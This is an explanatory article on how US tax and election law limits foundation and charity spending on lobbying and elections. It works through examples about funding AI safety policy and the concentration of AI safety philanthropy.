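# Legal limits on foundation money and the role of individual donors in AI policy

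## The legal forms that money for AI policy can take

United States tax and election law restricts what foundations, charities and other donors may pay for when they try to change public policy. These restrictions strongly affect AI safety, the field that works to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, because a few very large donors supply most of its money. Donors can easily fund research on AI risk through almost any legal form. Efforts to pass AI laws are harder to fund because most charitable money comes with limits on lobbying, and no charity may back a candidate. Most of these rules are federal, but state law governs campaigns for state office.

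Suppose a donor has $1 million in cash and an income of $2 million this year, and wants one state's legislature to pass an AI safety bill. The money could pay for research that supports the case for the bill. It could pay for lobbying, which in tax law means trying to influence specific legislation, either by approaching legislators (direct lobbying) or by urging the public to approach them (grassroots lobbying). Or it could pay for election work to elect more legislators who favor the bill. Which of these the donor can fund depends on who receives the money first.

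### Seven places to put $1 million

A private foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, usually funded by one person, family or company. The donor can take a deduction, sit on the board and choose every grant. The foundation may not spend money to lobby or to elect a candidate. If it lobbies, it owes a penalty tax on the money spent, which the code calls a taxable expenditure. It can pay for research and nonpartisan voter education. Inside Philanthropy's *What Can—and Can’t—Philanthropy do in Terms of Advocacy, Policy, and Politics?* explains that a foundation can also help a charity that lobbies by making a general support grant, which the recipient may spend on any part of its work. The foundation must not earmark that grant for lobbying, whether by oral or written agreement.

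A public charity is any 501(c)(3) organization that is not a private foundation. Churches, schools and hospitals qualify by their type. Most others have to show that their money comes from a broad enough base, and the IRS's *Publicly supported charities* describes two ways to do so. The first is to get a substantial part of their support from the public, government or other publicly supported groups. The second suits organizations that earn part of their income from fees, such as theaters that sell tickets: more than a third of support must come from contributions, membership fees and earnings from the charity's own work, and no more than a third from investments. A public charity may lobby within limits, so some of the $1 million could pay directly for lobbying on the bill. But a charity that took nearly all its money from this one donor would have trouble keeping its status, because one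 donor's gifts generally count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support.

The deduction is also more generous. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* gives the yearly ceiling as 30 percent of income for gifts to a private foundation and 60 percent for gifts to a public charity. Congress has since made the higher ceiling permanent for cash. With an income of $2 million, the donor could deduct $600,000 this year after giving the million to a foundation, and close to the whole million after giving it to a public charity. (A floor that took effect in 2026 removes the first 0.5 percent of income, here $10,000.)

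Many donors open a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that lets them take the tax deduction first and recommend grants later. The charity owns the money, and the donor can stay anonymous. Grants cannot go to political campaigns. They normally go to other public charities, which may lobby within their own limits.

Section 501(c)(4) of the tax code exempts social welfare groups from income tax, and these groups are well suited to lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organization may spend the entire $1 million lobbying for the bill, and it may do some election work as long as that is not its main activity. The donor gets no charitable deduction, and the organization does not usually have to disclose its donors publicly.

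Election law governs the next two vehicles. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The donor could give the whole million to a super PAC that supports legislators who favor the bill. Contributions to a candidate's own campaign, known as hard money, are capped for each donor, so the donor could not give most of the million this way. Neither gift is deductible, and both go on the public record.

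The last option is a limited liability company, which is an ordinary business rather than a charity or political committee. Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, use one for their giving. Donors get no tax deduction for money they move into the company until the company passes it to a charity. In exchange, the company can fund research, lobby, invest, and spend on elections under the same election laws as other donors, and it doesn't have to publish a list of its grants.

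| Vehicle | Gift deductible? | Research | Lobbying | Election work | Donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes, up to 30% of income | Yes | No, though general support can reach charities that lobby | Nonpartisan voter work only | Yes, on its tax return |
| Public charity | Yes, up to 60% of income for cash | Yes | Yes, within limits | Nonpartisan voter work only | Usually not |
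| Donor-advised fund | Yes, as for a public charity | Yes | Mainly through charities that lobby | Nonpartisan voter work only | Usually not |
| 501(c)(4) organization | No | Yes | Yes, without limit | Yes, if not its main activity | Usually not |
| Super PAC | No | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Yes, without limit, apart from candidates | Yes |
| Candidate's campaign | No | No | No | Yes, within contribution limits | Yes, above a small sum |
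| Limited liability company | Only when it gives to a charity | Yes | Yes | Yes, under election law | Only for political gifts |

As Inside Philanthropy concludes, a funder who wants both a deduction and anonymity has to give up direct lobbying and campaign contributions. A donor who cares only about anonymity can still fund lobbying through a 501(c)(4) organization. Once donors have put money into a foundation or a donor-advised fund and claimed the deduction, they cannot take it back out to pay for a campaign, so someone who may want to do political work later has to keep some money outside both.

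### Why Congress set foundations apart in 1969

Before 1969, private foundations faced no stricter lobbying rules than other charities. They could lobby as long as this was "no substantial part" of their activities. Fishman (2020) notes in *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty* that larger foundations could lobby a good deal and still meet this test. Smaller ones could ignore the limit, knowing that they would probably keep their tax exemption.

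Most of the pressure for reform concerned family wealth rather than politics. In the 1950s and 1960s the business press recommended foundations as a way to pass a company to heirs without losing control of it to estate tax. The Treasury surveyed about 1,300 foundations and reported to Congress in 1965 that a minority were committing serious abuses. It proposed a ban on deals between foundations and their donors, a required yearly payout and a cap on business holdings, and Congress put all three into the Tax Reform Act of 1969. In *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*, Troyer (2000) stresses this long history to counter the common view that Congress simply acted in anger. But Troyer, a lawyer who testified at the 1969 hearings, also writes that few people foresaw the limits on lobbying and election activity, which came out of those hearings.

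One of several damaging episodes involved John Rooney, a congressman from Brooklyn. He told the House Ways and Means Committee that a wealthy challenger had visited churches and community groups during the campaign and announced grants to them from his own foundation. Rooney warned the members that the same thing would happen in their districts next. According to Fishman, that testimony led to the ban on foundation spending to influence elections.

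Most of the other examples involved the Ford Foundation. It had paid for a voter registration drive in Black neighborhoods of Cleveland before Carl Stokes was elected the city's first Black mayor, and Congress responded by allowing foundations to fund such drives only through nonpartisan groups that work in at least five states and in more than one election period. Ford had also given $131,000 to eight former aides of Senator Robert Kennedy after his assassination, which led to limits on grants to individuals. Its grants in a New York school dispute led to expenditure responsibility, the checks, contract terms and reports that a foundation must use when it funds a group that is not a public charity. Troyer thinks the school grants also helped bring about the lobbying ban, though the evidence for that seems weaker. Fishman adds that many Black Americans saw the new rules as a backlash against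 civil rights work.

Congress justified the limits on foundations with a principle as well as a grievance. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation set out the principle in the *General Explanation of the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1970), in a passage that Philanthropy Daily reprints. The staff wrote that foundations are "stewards of public trusts" and that their assets no longer have the status of money that individuals may use in any lawful way. On this view, a donor with $1 million is free to spend it on politics until it enters the foundation. The principle does not explain why public charities, whose donors also take deductions, kept some freedom to lobby. Troyer attributes the difference to Congress having heard years of evidence about abuses at foundations and nothing similar about public charities.

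### How concentrated AI safety funding is

A rule that binds foundations matters more in AI safety than it would in a field with thousands of mid-sized donors, because AI safety has one dominant funder. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, researches causes and directs grants on behalf of wealthy donors. Its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. The couple rely on Coefficient to find and assess grants.

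The best recent figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on November 1. It puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at $409 million. Next were Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, with $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic with $30 million. The available 2025 figures total about $566 million, of which Coefficient accounts for 72 percent. The figures are partly guesses and count some money twice, so that share could be off by several points, but Coefficient would still account for most of the total.

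It may be lower in 2026. Manifund expects $1 billion from Coefficient, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and $200 million from Longview. On those forecasts Coefficient's share falls to about 54 percent, and even that is probably too high, because its $1 billion covers other catastrophic risks such as pandemics. (Coefficient's giving for all causes is larger still. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that it is on track for $2 billion this year, but TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* adds that about half of that is a one-time increase for global health.)

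Counting organizations understates how much funding depends on one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, with over $200 million coming from donors other than Good Ventures. Roughly four-fifths therefore came from Tuna and Moskovitz. Moskovitz also joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a second funder in 2026, and is providing $29 million of the $63 million recommended in its main round. A group that Coefficient turns down and the Fund accepts may therefore still get part of its money from the same fortune.

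Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes a better test of concentration than counting funders, which is whether anyone else could become a grantee's main supporter if the largest one left. Lewars thinks that for many grantees no one could, and recalls strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Lewars runs an advisory firm for major donors and admits to a conflict of interest in urging them to spread their money around. Still, the 2025 figures fit the argument, since replacing a $10 million Coefficient grant would have taken a sixth of Longview's entire AI safety giving that year.

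### The claim about individual donors

Some donors and advisers in AI safety draw a practical conclusion from all this. Their claim has three parts:

1. Foundations cannot pay for lobbying and election work.
2. Charities need more than one funder, because the public support test discounts very large gifts from a single source.
3. Individuals therefore have a distinct role, both in paying for advocacy and politics and in broadening the support of charities.

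The first part is too broad, since a general support grant can go to a charity that lobbies. The second depends on what kind of funders the others are, because money from government and publicly supported charities can count in full. The third does not follow from tax law alone. Lewars wants new funders to back what the existing giants "can't, won't or shouldn't", and gives 501(c)(4) activity as an example, but a legal bar and a decision to stay away call for different remedies. Coefficient Giving has told prospective donors that they could support areas and organizations that Good Ventures is not well positioned to fund, which could mean either that the law prevents Good Ventures from funding them or that it has chosen not to.

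The largest donors are also individuals, so Tuna and Moskovitz can give personal money to a 501(c)(4) organization or a super PAC, just as the donor with $1 million can. Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company with several affiliated tax-exempt nonprofits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so it is not a foundation either. The foundation rules apply to the money that Tuna and Moskovitz have already put into Good Ventures, but not to the rest of their fortune.

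## What private foundations may not pay for: the lobbying ban and its exceptions

Section 4945 of the tax code imposes a penalty tax on lobbying by Good Ventures or any other private foundation. It also taxes four other kinds of spending: efforts to influence an election or register voters, grants to individuals for travel or study under procedures that the IRS has not approved, grants made without expenditure responsibility to most groups other than public charities, and spending that serves no charitable purpose. *Private Foundation Grants to Public Charities Engaged in Advocacy on Environmental Issues* (1999), a legal outline for foundation staff, calls the lobbying ban "absolute" but also "narrow", since the tax applies to any amount of lobbying but the definition leaves out much of what people would ordinarily call lobbying.

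### The taxes and the duty to correct

A foundation owes a 20 percent tax on any taxable expenditure. The amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Taxes on taxable expenditures*, a current text of the statute, show that Congress doubled the rate from 10 percent in 2006 and has not changed it since. Some sources still give the old rate, including the 1999 outline and the copy of the Treasury's regulation in Missouri Southern State University's *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*.

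If a foundation manager, such as a director or trustee, agrees to the spending knowing it is taxable, the manager personally owes a further 5 percent of the amount spent. According to the IRS, a manager who acted on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion does not owe this tax. If the foundation fails to correct the expenditure, it owes another 100 percent, and a manager who refused to agree to the correction owes 50 percent. For any one expenditure, the 5 percent tax is capped at $10,000 and the 50 percent tax at $20,000, for all managers combined.

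If a foundation pays a lobbyist $100,000 to win votes for an AI safety bill, it owes a 20 percent tax of $20,000, and the directors who knowingly approved the payment owe $5,000 between them. If the foundation never corrects the payment, it owes another $100,000, and the directors who refused to correct it owe $20,000. The lobbying then costs the foundation $220,000 in total, so it cannot treat the 20 percent tax as a fee for permission to lobby. If lobbying becomes a substantial part of its activities, it can also lose its tax exemption.

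To correct a taxable expenditure, a foundation must recover as much of the money as possible, although it need not sue someone who could not pay. If it cannot recover everything, the IRS may require it to withhold unpaid installments, stop funding that recipient, or report on all its spending every quarter, under the regulation that Missouri Southern State University reprints. The foundation has until 90 days after the IRS mails a notice of deficiency for the 100 percent tax to make the correction, according to the IRS's *Correction period taxable expenditures by private foundation*. The first tax is automatic, but the IRS's *Private foundation excise taxes* explains that the agency may set it aside if the foundation had reasonable cause and corrected the mistake in time.

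Foundations report very little of this tax. The IRS's *Excise Taxes Reported by Charities, Private Foundations, and Split-Interest Trusts* gives a national total of $1,606,533 for 2024, covering all five kinds of taxable expenditures. The previous year's edition gives $3,887,969. At a rate of 20 percent, the 2024 total implies at most about $8 million of improper spending, only part of which was lobbying. Organizations report these taxes on their own returns, so the low totals could reflect careful compliance, weak enforcement, or both.

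### Direct and grassroots lobbying

Foundations use the definition of lobbying that the Treasury wrote for public charities. It appears in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The definition has several elements, and a communication that lacks any one is generally not lobbying.

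Direct lobbying is a communication to a legislator or a legislator's staff that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A communication to another government official can also qualify if the official may help shape the legislation and the communication's main purpose is to influence it. Grassroots lobbying is a communication to the public that refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it, and encourages people to act on it.

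Specific legislation includes any bill that a legislator has introduced, as well as any proposal that the organization supports or opposes, even if nobody has introduced it. For example, a newsletter that praises one state's law and urges readers in another state to ask their legislators for the same law is lobbying, even if no such bill exists there yet. Slogans are harder to classify. In one eCFR example, a pamphlet has a coupon for readers to send to legislators that reads "I support a drug-free America". This is not lobbying, because the phrase does not identify a particular bill. A pamphlet asking readers to call their senators about the "President's plan for a drug-free America" is lobbying, because people widely use that name for a bill before Congress. A petition for "safe AI" would probably not be lobbying, because the phrase does not identify a particular bill.

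According to the 1999 outline, there are no clear criteria for when a policy idea is detailed enough to count as specific legislation. This is a problem for think tanks, whose papers often end with advice to Congress. A recommendation that Congress regulate the most capable AI systems is probably too general to count, but draft bill text that a group wants a legislator to sponsor is specific enough.

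For grassroots lobbying, the call to action can take four forms:

- telling people to contact a legislator, or another official who helps to shape legislation;
- giving a legislator's address, telephone number or similar details;
- providing a petition, postcard or similar material to send;
- identifying a legislator who will vote on the bill as opposed, undecided, the reader's own representative, or a member of the committee considering it.

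Naming the bill's main sponsor to identify the bill does not count.

Because grassroots lobbying requires a call to action, a foundation can pay for an advertisement that attacks a bill by name. In one of the regulation's examples, an organization spends three weeks running advertisements against a state bill to ban guns. The advertisements call the bill "outrageous" and show a family being robbed at gunpoint, but they do not urge anyone to act. A committee votes the bill down sixteen days after the last advertisement runs. None of the advertisements counts as lobbying, so a foundation could run the same sort of campaign against a bill that weakened AI safety rules.

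The sixteen days matter because a stricter rule covers paid mass media advertisements that appear within two weeks before a legislature or full committee votes on a highly publicized bill. The IRS presumes that such an advertisement is grassroots lobbying if it reflects a view on the bill's general subject and either refers to the bill or encourages people to contact legislators about the subject. The organization can rebut the presumption by showing that it regularly runs such advertisements or that the timing was unrelated to the vote. The definition of mass media lists television, radio, billboards, and general newspapers and magazines, but not the internet, so it is not obvious how the presumption applies to online advertising.

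### What counts as legislation

Legislation means acts, bills, resolutions and similar measures before Congress, a state legislature, a local council or a similar body. The 1999 outline includes foreign legislatures, so on that reading a foundation could not pay someone to lobby the European Parliament about an AI law. Senate confirmation votes also count as legislation, so a foundation that asked the public to write to senators about a cabinet nominee who would oversee AI policy would be engaging in grassroots lobbying.

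A ballot measure becomes specific legislation when its supporters first circulate a petition for signatures. Voters then count as legislators, so a message to them that refers to the measure and takes a side is direct lobbying, even without a call to action.

A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation from when the President's representative begins to negotiate with the other countries. This could matter a good deal for AI, since some proposals for controlling it depend on international agreements. A foundation may pay people to argue that the United States should seek a treaty on advanced AI, but once negotiations begin, it may not pay them to press the State Department or senators for particular terms unless an exception applies.

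The lobbying ban covers legislation, which does not include agency rules, executive orders, court decisions, or decisions by special-purpose bodies such as school boards and zoning boards. The law firm Adler & Colvin lists attempts to influence executive, administrative and judicial decisions among the activities a foundation may fund. A foundation can therefore pay staff to press the Commerce Department for stricter rules on exporting AI chips, but not to press Congress for a bill requiring those rules.

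The purpose of a communication can matter more than who receives it. A foundation may ask a member of Congress to write to an agency about a proposed regulation, because the regulation is not legislation, but it may not ask an agency official to testify in favor of a bill. The eCFR makes a similar distinction for parks. A group may urge a park authority to buy land, even though the authority will eventually need money from the legislature. The group is lobbying if it gives the authority a proposed budget to submit to legislators. By analogy, a foundation could urge an AI standards agency to test more models but could not write the agency's budget request to Congress.

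Two more of the regulation's examples are relevant to AI safety. In one, a state passes a law on licensing day care providers, and a week later an organization sends an agency detailed draft rules. This is not lobbying, because the legislature has finished its work and the agency is deciding how to carry out the law. In the other, an organization writes a safety code for electrical wiring that professionals use and several states later write into law. Writing the code is not lobbying, because its main purpose was public safety. Only the cost of persuading legislators to adopt it counts as lobbying. A foundation could pay for AI safety standards on the same basis if developers had a real use for them apart from any bill.

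### The four exceptions

Some communications that meet the definition of lobbying are still exempt from the tax. The exception most useful to research groups covers nonpartisan analysis, study or research. *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a nonpartisan study to endorse a pending bill if the study sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The foundation may not aim the study only at people on one side of the issue, and the study may not directly encourage readers to contact legislators.

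The regulation illustrates this with a study that finds a pesticide extremely harmful, calls a pending Senate bill a much-needed remedy, and names undecided senators on the committee. The study qualifies for the exception because it also includes the pesticide's known or potential advantages. It would no longer qualify if it also asked readers to write to those senators, because the exception allows weaker forms of encouragement, such as identifying the senators, but not an explicit request.

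According to the 1999 outline, a report on a pesticide bill would not necessarily have to present the chemical industry's research disputing the harm, but the regulation's examples suggest a stricter standard for including opposing evidence. In one, a foundation's consultant writes a fact sheet that cites experiments supporting its conclusions and omits every experiment that disputes them. The foundation distributes 10,000 copies, and the exception does not cover the cost. A foundation paying for a report that endorses an AI bill would be safer if the report included the best evidence against the bill.

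A study can also lose its protection if it is later used for lobbying. In another example, an organization spends $5,000 preparing a balanced report for a campaign on drug legislation. It keeps copies at its office, then mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. The cost of preparing the report now counts as grassroots lobbying, along with the mailing. If the organization had first sent the report to universities and newspapers, as widely as such reports are usually distributed, only the letter and the costs of copying and mailing would have counted. The rule applies only to grassroots lobbying, and it excludes research costs from more than six months before the first lobbying use.

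The exception for technical advice applies when a legislative committee or other government body asks for help in writing. The request must come in the name of the body, and every member must be able to see the answer. The Code of Federal Regulations gives three versions of a case in which an organization sends the Senate a report opposing a Supreme Court nominee. The exception does not apply if a senator's staff asked for the report by telephone. It also does not apply if the senator asked by letter, because one member cannot speak for the committee. The report qualifies if the committee itself asked in writing for an evaluation and a recommendation. The answer need not be balanced, and it may include opinions that the committee asked for or that relate directly to the material it requested.

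Foundations may also lobby in self-defense on legislation that might affect their existence, powers, duties, tax-exempt status or ability to receive deductible gifts, and they may propose such legislation themselves. The exception covers communication with legislators and officials, but not appeals to the public. It also does not cover every bill that touches a foundation's work. In the regulation's example, a foundation that cares for elderly people opposes a bill to have the state take over some of that care. This does not count as self-defense because the bill would affect only the scope of the foundation's future activities. A foundation could therefore oppose a bill that barred foundations from funding AI research, but it could not lobby for public money for AI safety on the ground that it funds the same work.

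The remaining exception covers discussion of broad social, economic and similar problems, even while legislators are considering a bill on the same subject. The discussion must not address the merits of a specific proposal or directly encourage people to contact officials. The 1999 outline gives the example of a meeting with a member of Congress about haze in the Smoky Mountains while the Clean Air Act is up for renewal. The meeting is not lobbying so long as nobody refers to the Act. A foundation could likewise brief senators on how AI might help someone build a biological weapon. This exception mostly confirms what the definition of lobbying already implies, since such a briefing doesn't refer to specific legislation.

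Apart from these four, a narrower rule lets a foundation exchange information with officials about a program it funds, or might fund, jointly with the government.

### Six examples from AI policy

The table shows how these rules apply to work that a foundation might pay for directly, assuming that the advertisement and the ballot campaign each take a side.

| Activity | Lobbying? | Reason | What could change the answer |
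|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems | No | It refers to no specific legislation | Adding draft bill text and promoting it to legislators |
| Report that endorses a named bill | No, if full and fair | It qualifies as nonpartisan analysis | Asking readers to contact legislators |
| Meeting with a standards agency about AI testing | No | An agency is not a legislative body | Asking the agency to support a bill |
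| Testimony that a committee requested in writing | No | It qualifies as technical advice | An invitation by telephone, or from one member alone |
| Advertisement asking voters to call a senator about a bill | Yes, grassroots | It has every element, including a call to action | Removing the request and the senator's name, and avoiding the two weeks before a vote |
| Campaign on a data center ballot measure | Yes, direct | The voters count as legislators | Replacing the campaign with a balanced study |

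The report that endorses a bill is the hardest of these to classify, because the answer depends partly on who receives it. A one-sided report published only for the general public is not grassroots lobbying unless it includes a call to action, but sending the same report to legislators is direct lobbying even without one. A balanced report can go to both the public and legislators. The exception that permits this does not allow the foundation to aim the report at one side, so the foundation should send it to opponents of the bill as well as supporters.

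An expert who testifies against a bill uninvited is engaging in direct lobbying, unless the testimony is full and fair enough to count as nonpartisan analysis. If the committee requests the testimony in writing, the expert can argue for one side without it counting as lobbying. A written request in the committee's own name is therefore valuable to a foundation with its own policy staff.

Whether a foundation may pay for a campaign against a data center depends largely on who makes the decision. If the data center is on the ballot, the foundation may not pay for flyers telling residents to vote against it, and doing so can trigger the tax. If a zoning board is deciding whether to allow it, the foundation may pay for flyers opposing the data center and for someone to argue against it at the board's meeting.

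### How much AI policy work a foundation can fund

A foundation can fund most kinds of AI policy work. If the donor had already put the $1 million into a foundation, the foundation could still spend all of it on work that helps the state's AI safety bill. It could commission a balanced study that endorses the bill and send it to every legislator. It could brief those legislators on the risks of AI without discussing the bill, answer a committee's written questions, and run ads supporting the bill without a call to action. If the bill passed, the foundation could pay experts to draft rules for the agency implementing it.

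The foundation could not pay a lobbyist to ask legislators for their votes or negotiate amendments, or fund a campaign asking voters to call their representatives. These activities may be a small part of a policy group's budget, but they matter most in the last weeks before a vote, when a published study is a poor substitute for a negotiator. The ban is therefore a serious obstacle for a funder trying to get a particular bill passed, but a minor one for a funder who wants to develop AI policy ideas or influence agencies.

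## How foundation grants can reach charities that lobby

A private foundation may not pay a lobbyist, but it may fund a public charity that employs one. Treasury regulations protect general support grants, as well as grants for a particular project that do not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. A separate limit on the charity determines how much of the money it can spend on lobbying.

### General support grants

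A foundation owes no tax on a general support grant not earmarked for lobbying, even if the charity spends the whole grant on lobbying. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a charity tells a foundation that it lobbies the state legislature about mental health law as a small part of its work. The foundation makes a general support grant and owes no tax when the charity spends the money on lobbying.

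The foundation may therefore know that the charity lobbies, and even hope that it will, but the two can't agree that the grant will pay for lobbying. To show that they haven't, the grant agreement can state that no oral or written agreement directs the money to lobbying. In a letter to a charity that teaches other charities about lobbying, the IRS (2004) said it will accept such a statement unless it has evidence to the contrary. The letter is general information rather than a binding ruling, but it follows the regulation closely. A program officer who reads a group's plan to lobby for an AI safety bill can recommend general support for the group, but can't offer $200,000 on condition that the group spends it on lobbying for the bill.

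The foundation keeps this protection even if the charity exceeds its lobbying limit. In another of the regulation's examples, a foundation gives $200,000 to a charity that spends over $7 million a year. The foundation knows the charity has exceeded its limit in some earlier years, though never by enough to endanger its tax exemption. After receiving the grant, the charity lobbies so heavily that it loses its exemption, but the foundation still owes nothing. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, this protection is not available to a foundation that controls the charity or already knew the IRS had told the charity its status was changing.

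### Project grants

Many foundations prefer to fund specific projects. They can fund a project that includes lobbying as long as they don't earmark the grant for lobbying and don't give more than the project's non-lobbying budget. In the regulation's example, a $200,000 project includes $20,000 of lobbying, so a foundation could give up to $180,000.

| Grant to the project | Taxable expenditure |
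|---|---|
| $150,000, not earmarked for lobbying | None |
| $180,000, with the charity's binding promise not to lobby with it | None |
| $200,000, not earmarked for lobbying | $20,000 |
| $150,000, with an instruction to spend $20,000 of it on a lobbyist | $20,000 |

The foundation's initial tax on a taxable expenditure of $20,000 would be $4,000. The charity's promise does not affect the tax on the $180,000 grant, because that grant is already within the limit.

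The foundation may rely on the charity's budget, or on a statement signed by one of the charity's officers, unless it has reason to doubt the figures. In one example, a university's budget for pesticide research includes no lobbying, but the university later uses some of the grant to send someone to testify on a bill in Congress. The foundation owes no tax on that money. A foundation is also generally safe if a charity later uses a study the foundation paid for in a lobbying campaign. This does not apply if the foundation made the grant mainly for lobbying, or if it knew or should have known that the charity was preparing the study mainly for that purpose.

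Several foundations can together pay for a whole project, including the lobbying. If two foundations each gave $100,000 to the $200,000 project, neither grant would exceed $180,000, so neither foundation would owe tax. Philanthropy New York's *Private Foundations and Legislative Advocacy* (2009) confirms that this works even when a project has no other funding, and according to the IRS letter, a foundation need not ask who the other funders are. One foundation can't get the same result by making two grants, because the limit applies to the total it gives the project that year. A project that depends on Good Ventures alone would need someone else to provide the last $20,000, unless Good Ventures gave the charity general support instead.

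A foundation making a grant over several years can test each year's payment separately or divide the total equally among the years, but the IRS's *Specific project grants* notes that it must use the same method throughout. The choice can determine whether the foundation owes tax. In the regulation's example, a foundation gives $300,000 to a three-year child care project that costs $200,000 a year. The charity plans to spend $10,000 on lobbying in the first year, $20,000 in the second and $100,000 in the third. The foundation pays $200,000 in the first year and $50,000 in each of the others. If it tests the actual payments, the first year's grant exceeds the non-lobbying budget by $10,000. If it divides the total equally, the grant is $100,000 a year, which is within the limit every year. An AI policy project could easily follow this pattern, with research first and most of the lobbying once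 a bill is close to a vote.

A foundation can owe tax if it learns that a charity's budget understated lobbying and pays again anyway. Suppose it promises $120,000 to another three-year project, in annual installments of $40,000. The project costs $100,000 a year, and the charity's budget allots half of that to lobbying. After the first payment, the foundation learns that the charity spent $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. The first payment isn't taxable, because the foundation had no reason to doubt the budget when it paid. But if it makes the second payment and the charity spends $90,000 on lobbying again, the foundation can no longer rely on the budget. Only $10,000 of the second year's spending went to other work, so $30,000 of the $40,000 payment is taxable. The foundation could have avoided the tax by withholding the second installment, as it does in a companion example.

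### How much the charity itself may lobby

Unless a public charity chooses a different test, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of its activities. Congress has never defined "substantial", and the courts haven't settled on a percentage. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2022), in a background paper for a Senate hearing, describes three of the main cases. In 1955 an appeals court decided that lobbying was not substantial when it made up less than 5 percent of an organization's activities. A later court rejected percentages and said that judges should weigh lobbying against an organization's overall purposes. In 1974 another court found lobbying substantial at roughly 16 to 20 percent of spending, partly because it was important to the organization's mission. Volunteers' time also counts, so a charity can't tell from its accounts alone whether its lobbying is substantial.

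A charity that fails this test loses its exemption. Under the Internal Revenue Code, it also owes 5 percent of what it spent on lobbying, and managers who approved the spending knowing it would likely end the exemption can owe another 5 percent. The IRS has no smaller penalty for substantial lobbying under this test.

Most public charities other than churches can replace the vague test with a fixed limit on lobbying spending by making an election under section 501(h) of the tax code. The charity files a short form, and the election covers that whole tax year, even if the charity files near the end of the year. It stays in effect until the charity revokes it. Only spending counts toward the limit, so a volunteer's call to a legislator does not.

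The charity may then spend on lobbying 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its budget, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of anything above that, up to a maximum of $1 million. Budget here means spending on the charity's exempt purposes, including administration and the lobbying itself but not a separate fundraising department. Up to a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying. Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the same scale, so the limits were still in force in June. For AI policy charities of three sizes they work out as follows:

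| Annual budget | First $500,000 (20%) | Next $500,000 (15%) | Next $500,000 (10%) | Remainder (5%) | Lobbying allowance | Grassroots limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $75,000 | $0 | $0 | $175,000 | $43,750 |
| $4 million | $100,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 | $125,000 | $350,000 | $87,500 |
| $20 million | $100,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 | $925,000 | $1,000,000, after the cap removes $150,000 | $250,000 |

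The smallest of these charities could spend 17.5 percent of its budget on lobbying, the middle one 8.75 percent and the largest 5 percent. For a charity with a $4 million budget, $350,000 could pay for two or three full-time lobbyists, but $87,500 would pay for only a small campaign to get voters to call their representatives. A charity with many members can do more, because the tax code treats urging its own members to contact legislators as direct lobbying, so the cost counts toward the larger limit only.

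A charity that exceeds either limit owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess. If it exceeds both, it pays on whichever excess is larger. For example, if the $4 million charity spends $300,000 on lobbying, including $150,000 on grassroots lobbying, it is within its overall limit but $62,500 over the grassroots limit, so it owes $15,625.

A charity under these limits loses its exemption only if its lobbying over four years exceeds 150 percent of its allowance for those years, or if its grassroots lobbying exceeds the grassroots limit by the same proportion. This allows one expensive lobbying campaign. The $4 million charity could spend its full $350,000 on direct lobbying for three years and then $1 million in the fourth, when an AI bill comes to a vote. It would owe a tax of $162,500, but its four-year total of $2.05 million would be just below the $2.1 million limit for keeping its exemption.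 A private foundation, by contrast, owes tax from its first dollar of lobbying.

Some funders are public charities, such as community foundations, which pool money from many donors in one area. Unlike private foundations, they may earmark grants for lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* explains that an earmarked grant counts toward the funder's lobbying limit, and again toward the recipient's when the recipient spends the money. Individual donors may also earmark gifts to a charity for lobbying, but they can't deduct them. A gift not earmarked for lobbying stays deductible even if the charity spends some of it on lobbying.

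### A cap that has not changed since 1976

Congress wrote the scale and the $1 million cap in 1976 without adjusting them for inflation, and prices have since risen more than fivefold. The cap affects only large charities, since the table in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* shows that a charity reaches it at a budget of $17 million. A charity with a budget of $100 million could spend at most 1 percent of it on lobbying.

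If Congress had multiplied every dollar figure in the scale by five, the charity with $1 million could spend $200,000 on lobbying, only $25,000 more than now. The charity with $20 million could spend $1.75 million instead of $1 million, and one with $100 million could spend $5 million. Inflation has also hurt medium-sized charities. The charity with $4 million could spend $725,000 on the adjusted scale, about twice its present allowance.

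Several small charities can therefore lobby more than one large charity with the same total budget. Twenty independent groups with $1 million each could spend a total of $3.5 million on lobbying, compared with $1 million for a single group with $20 million. A large charity can't raise its limit just by splitting itself up, because the code treats affiliated charities as one if one controls another's decisions about legislation, for example through a shared board. But a foundation that wants to support lobbying for AI safety could legally spread its general support among several independent groups.

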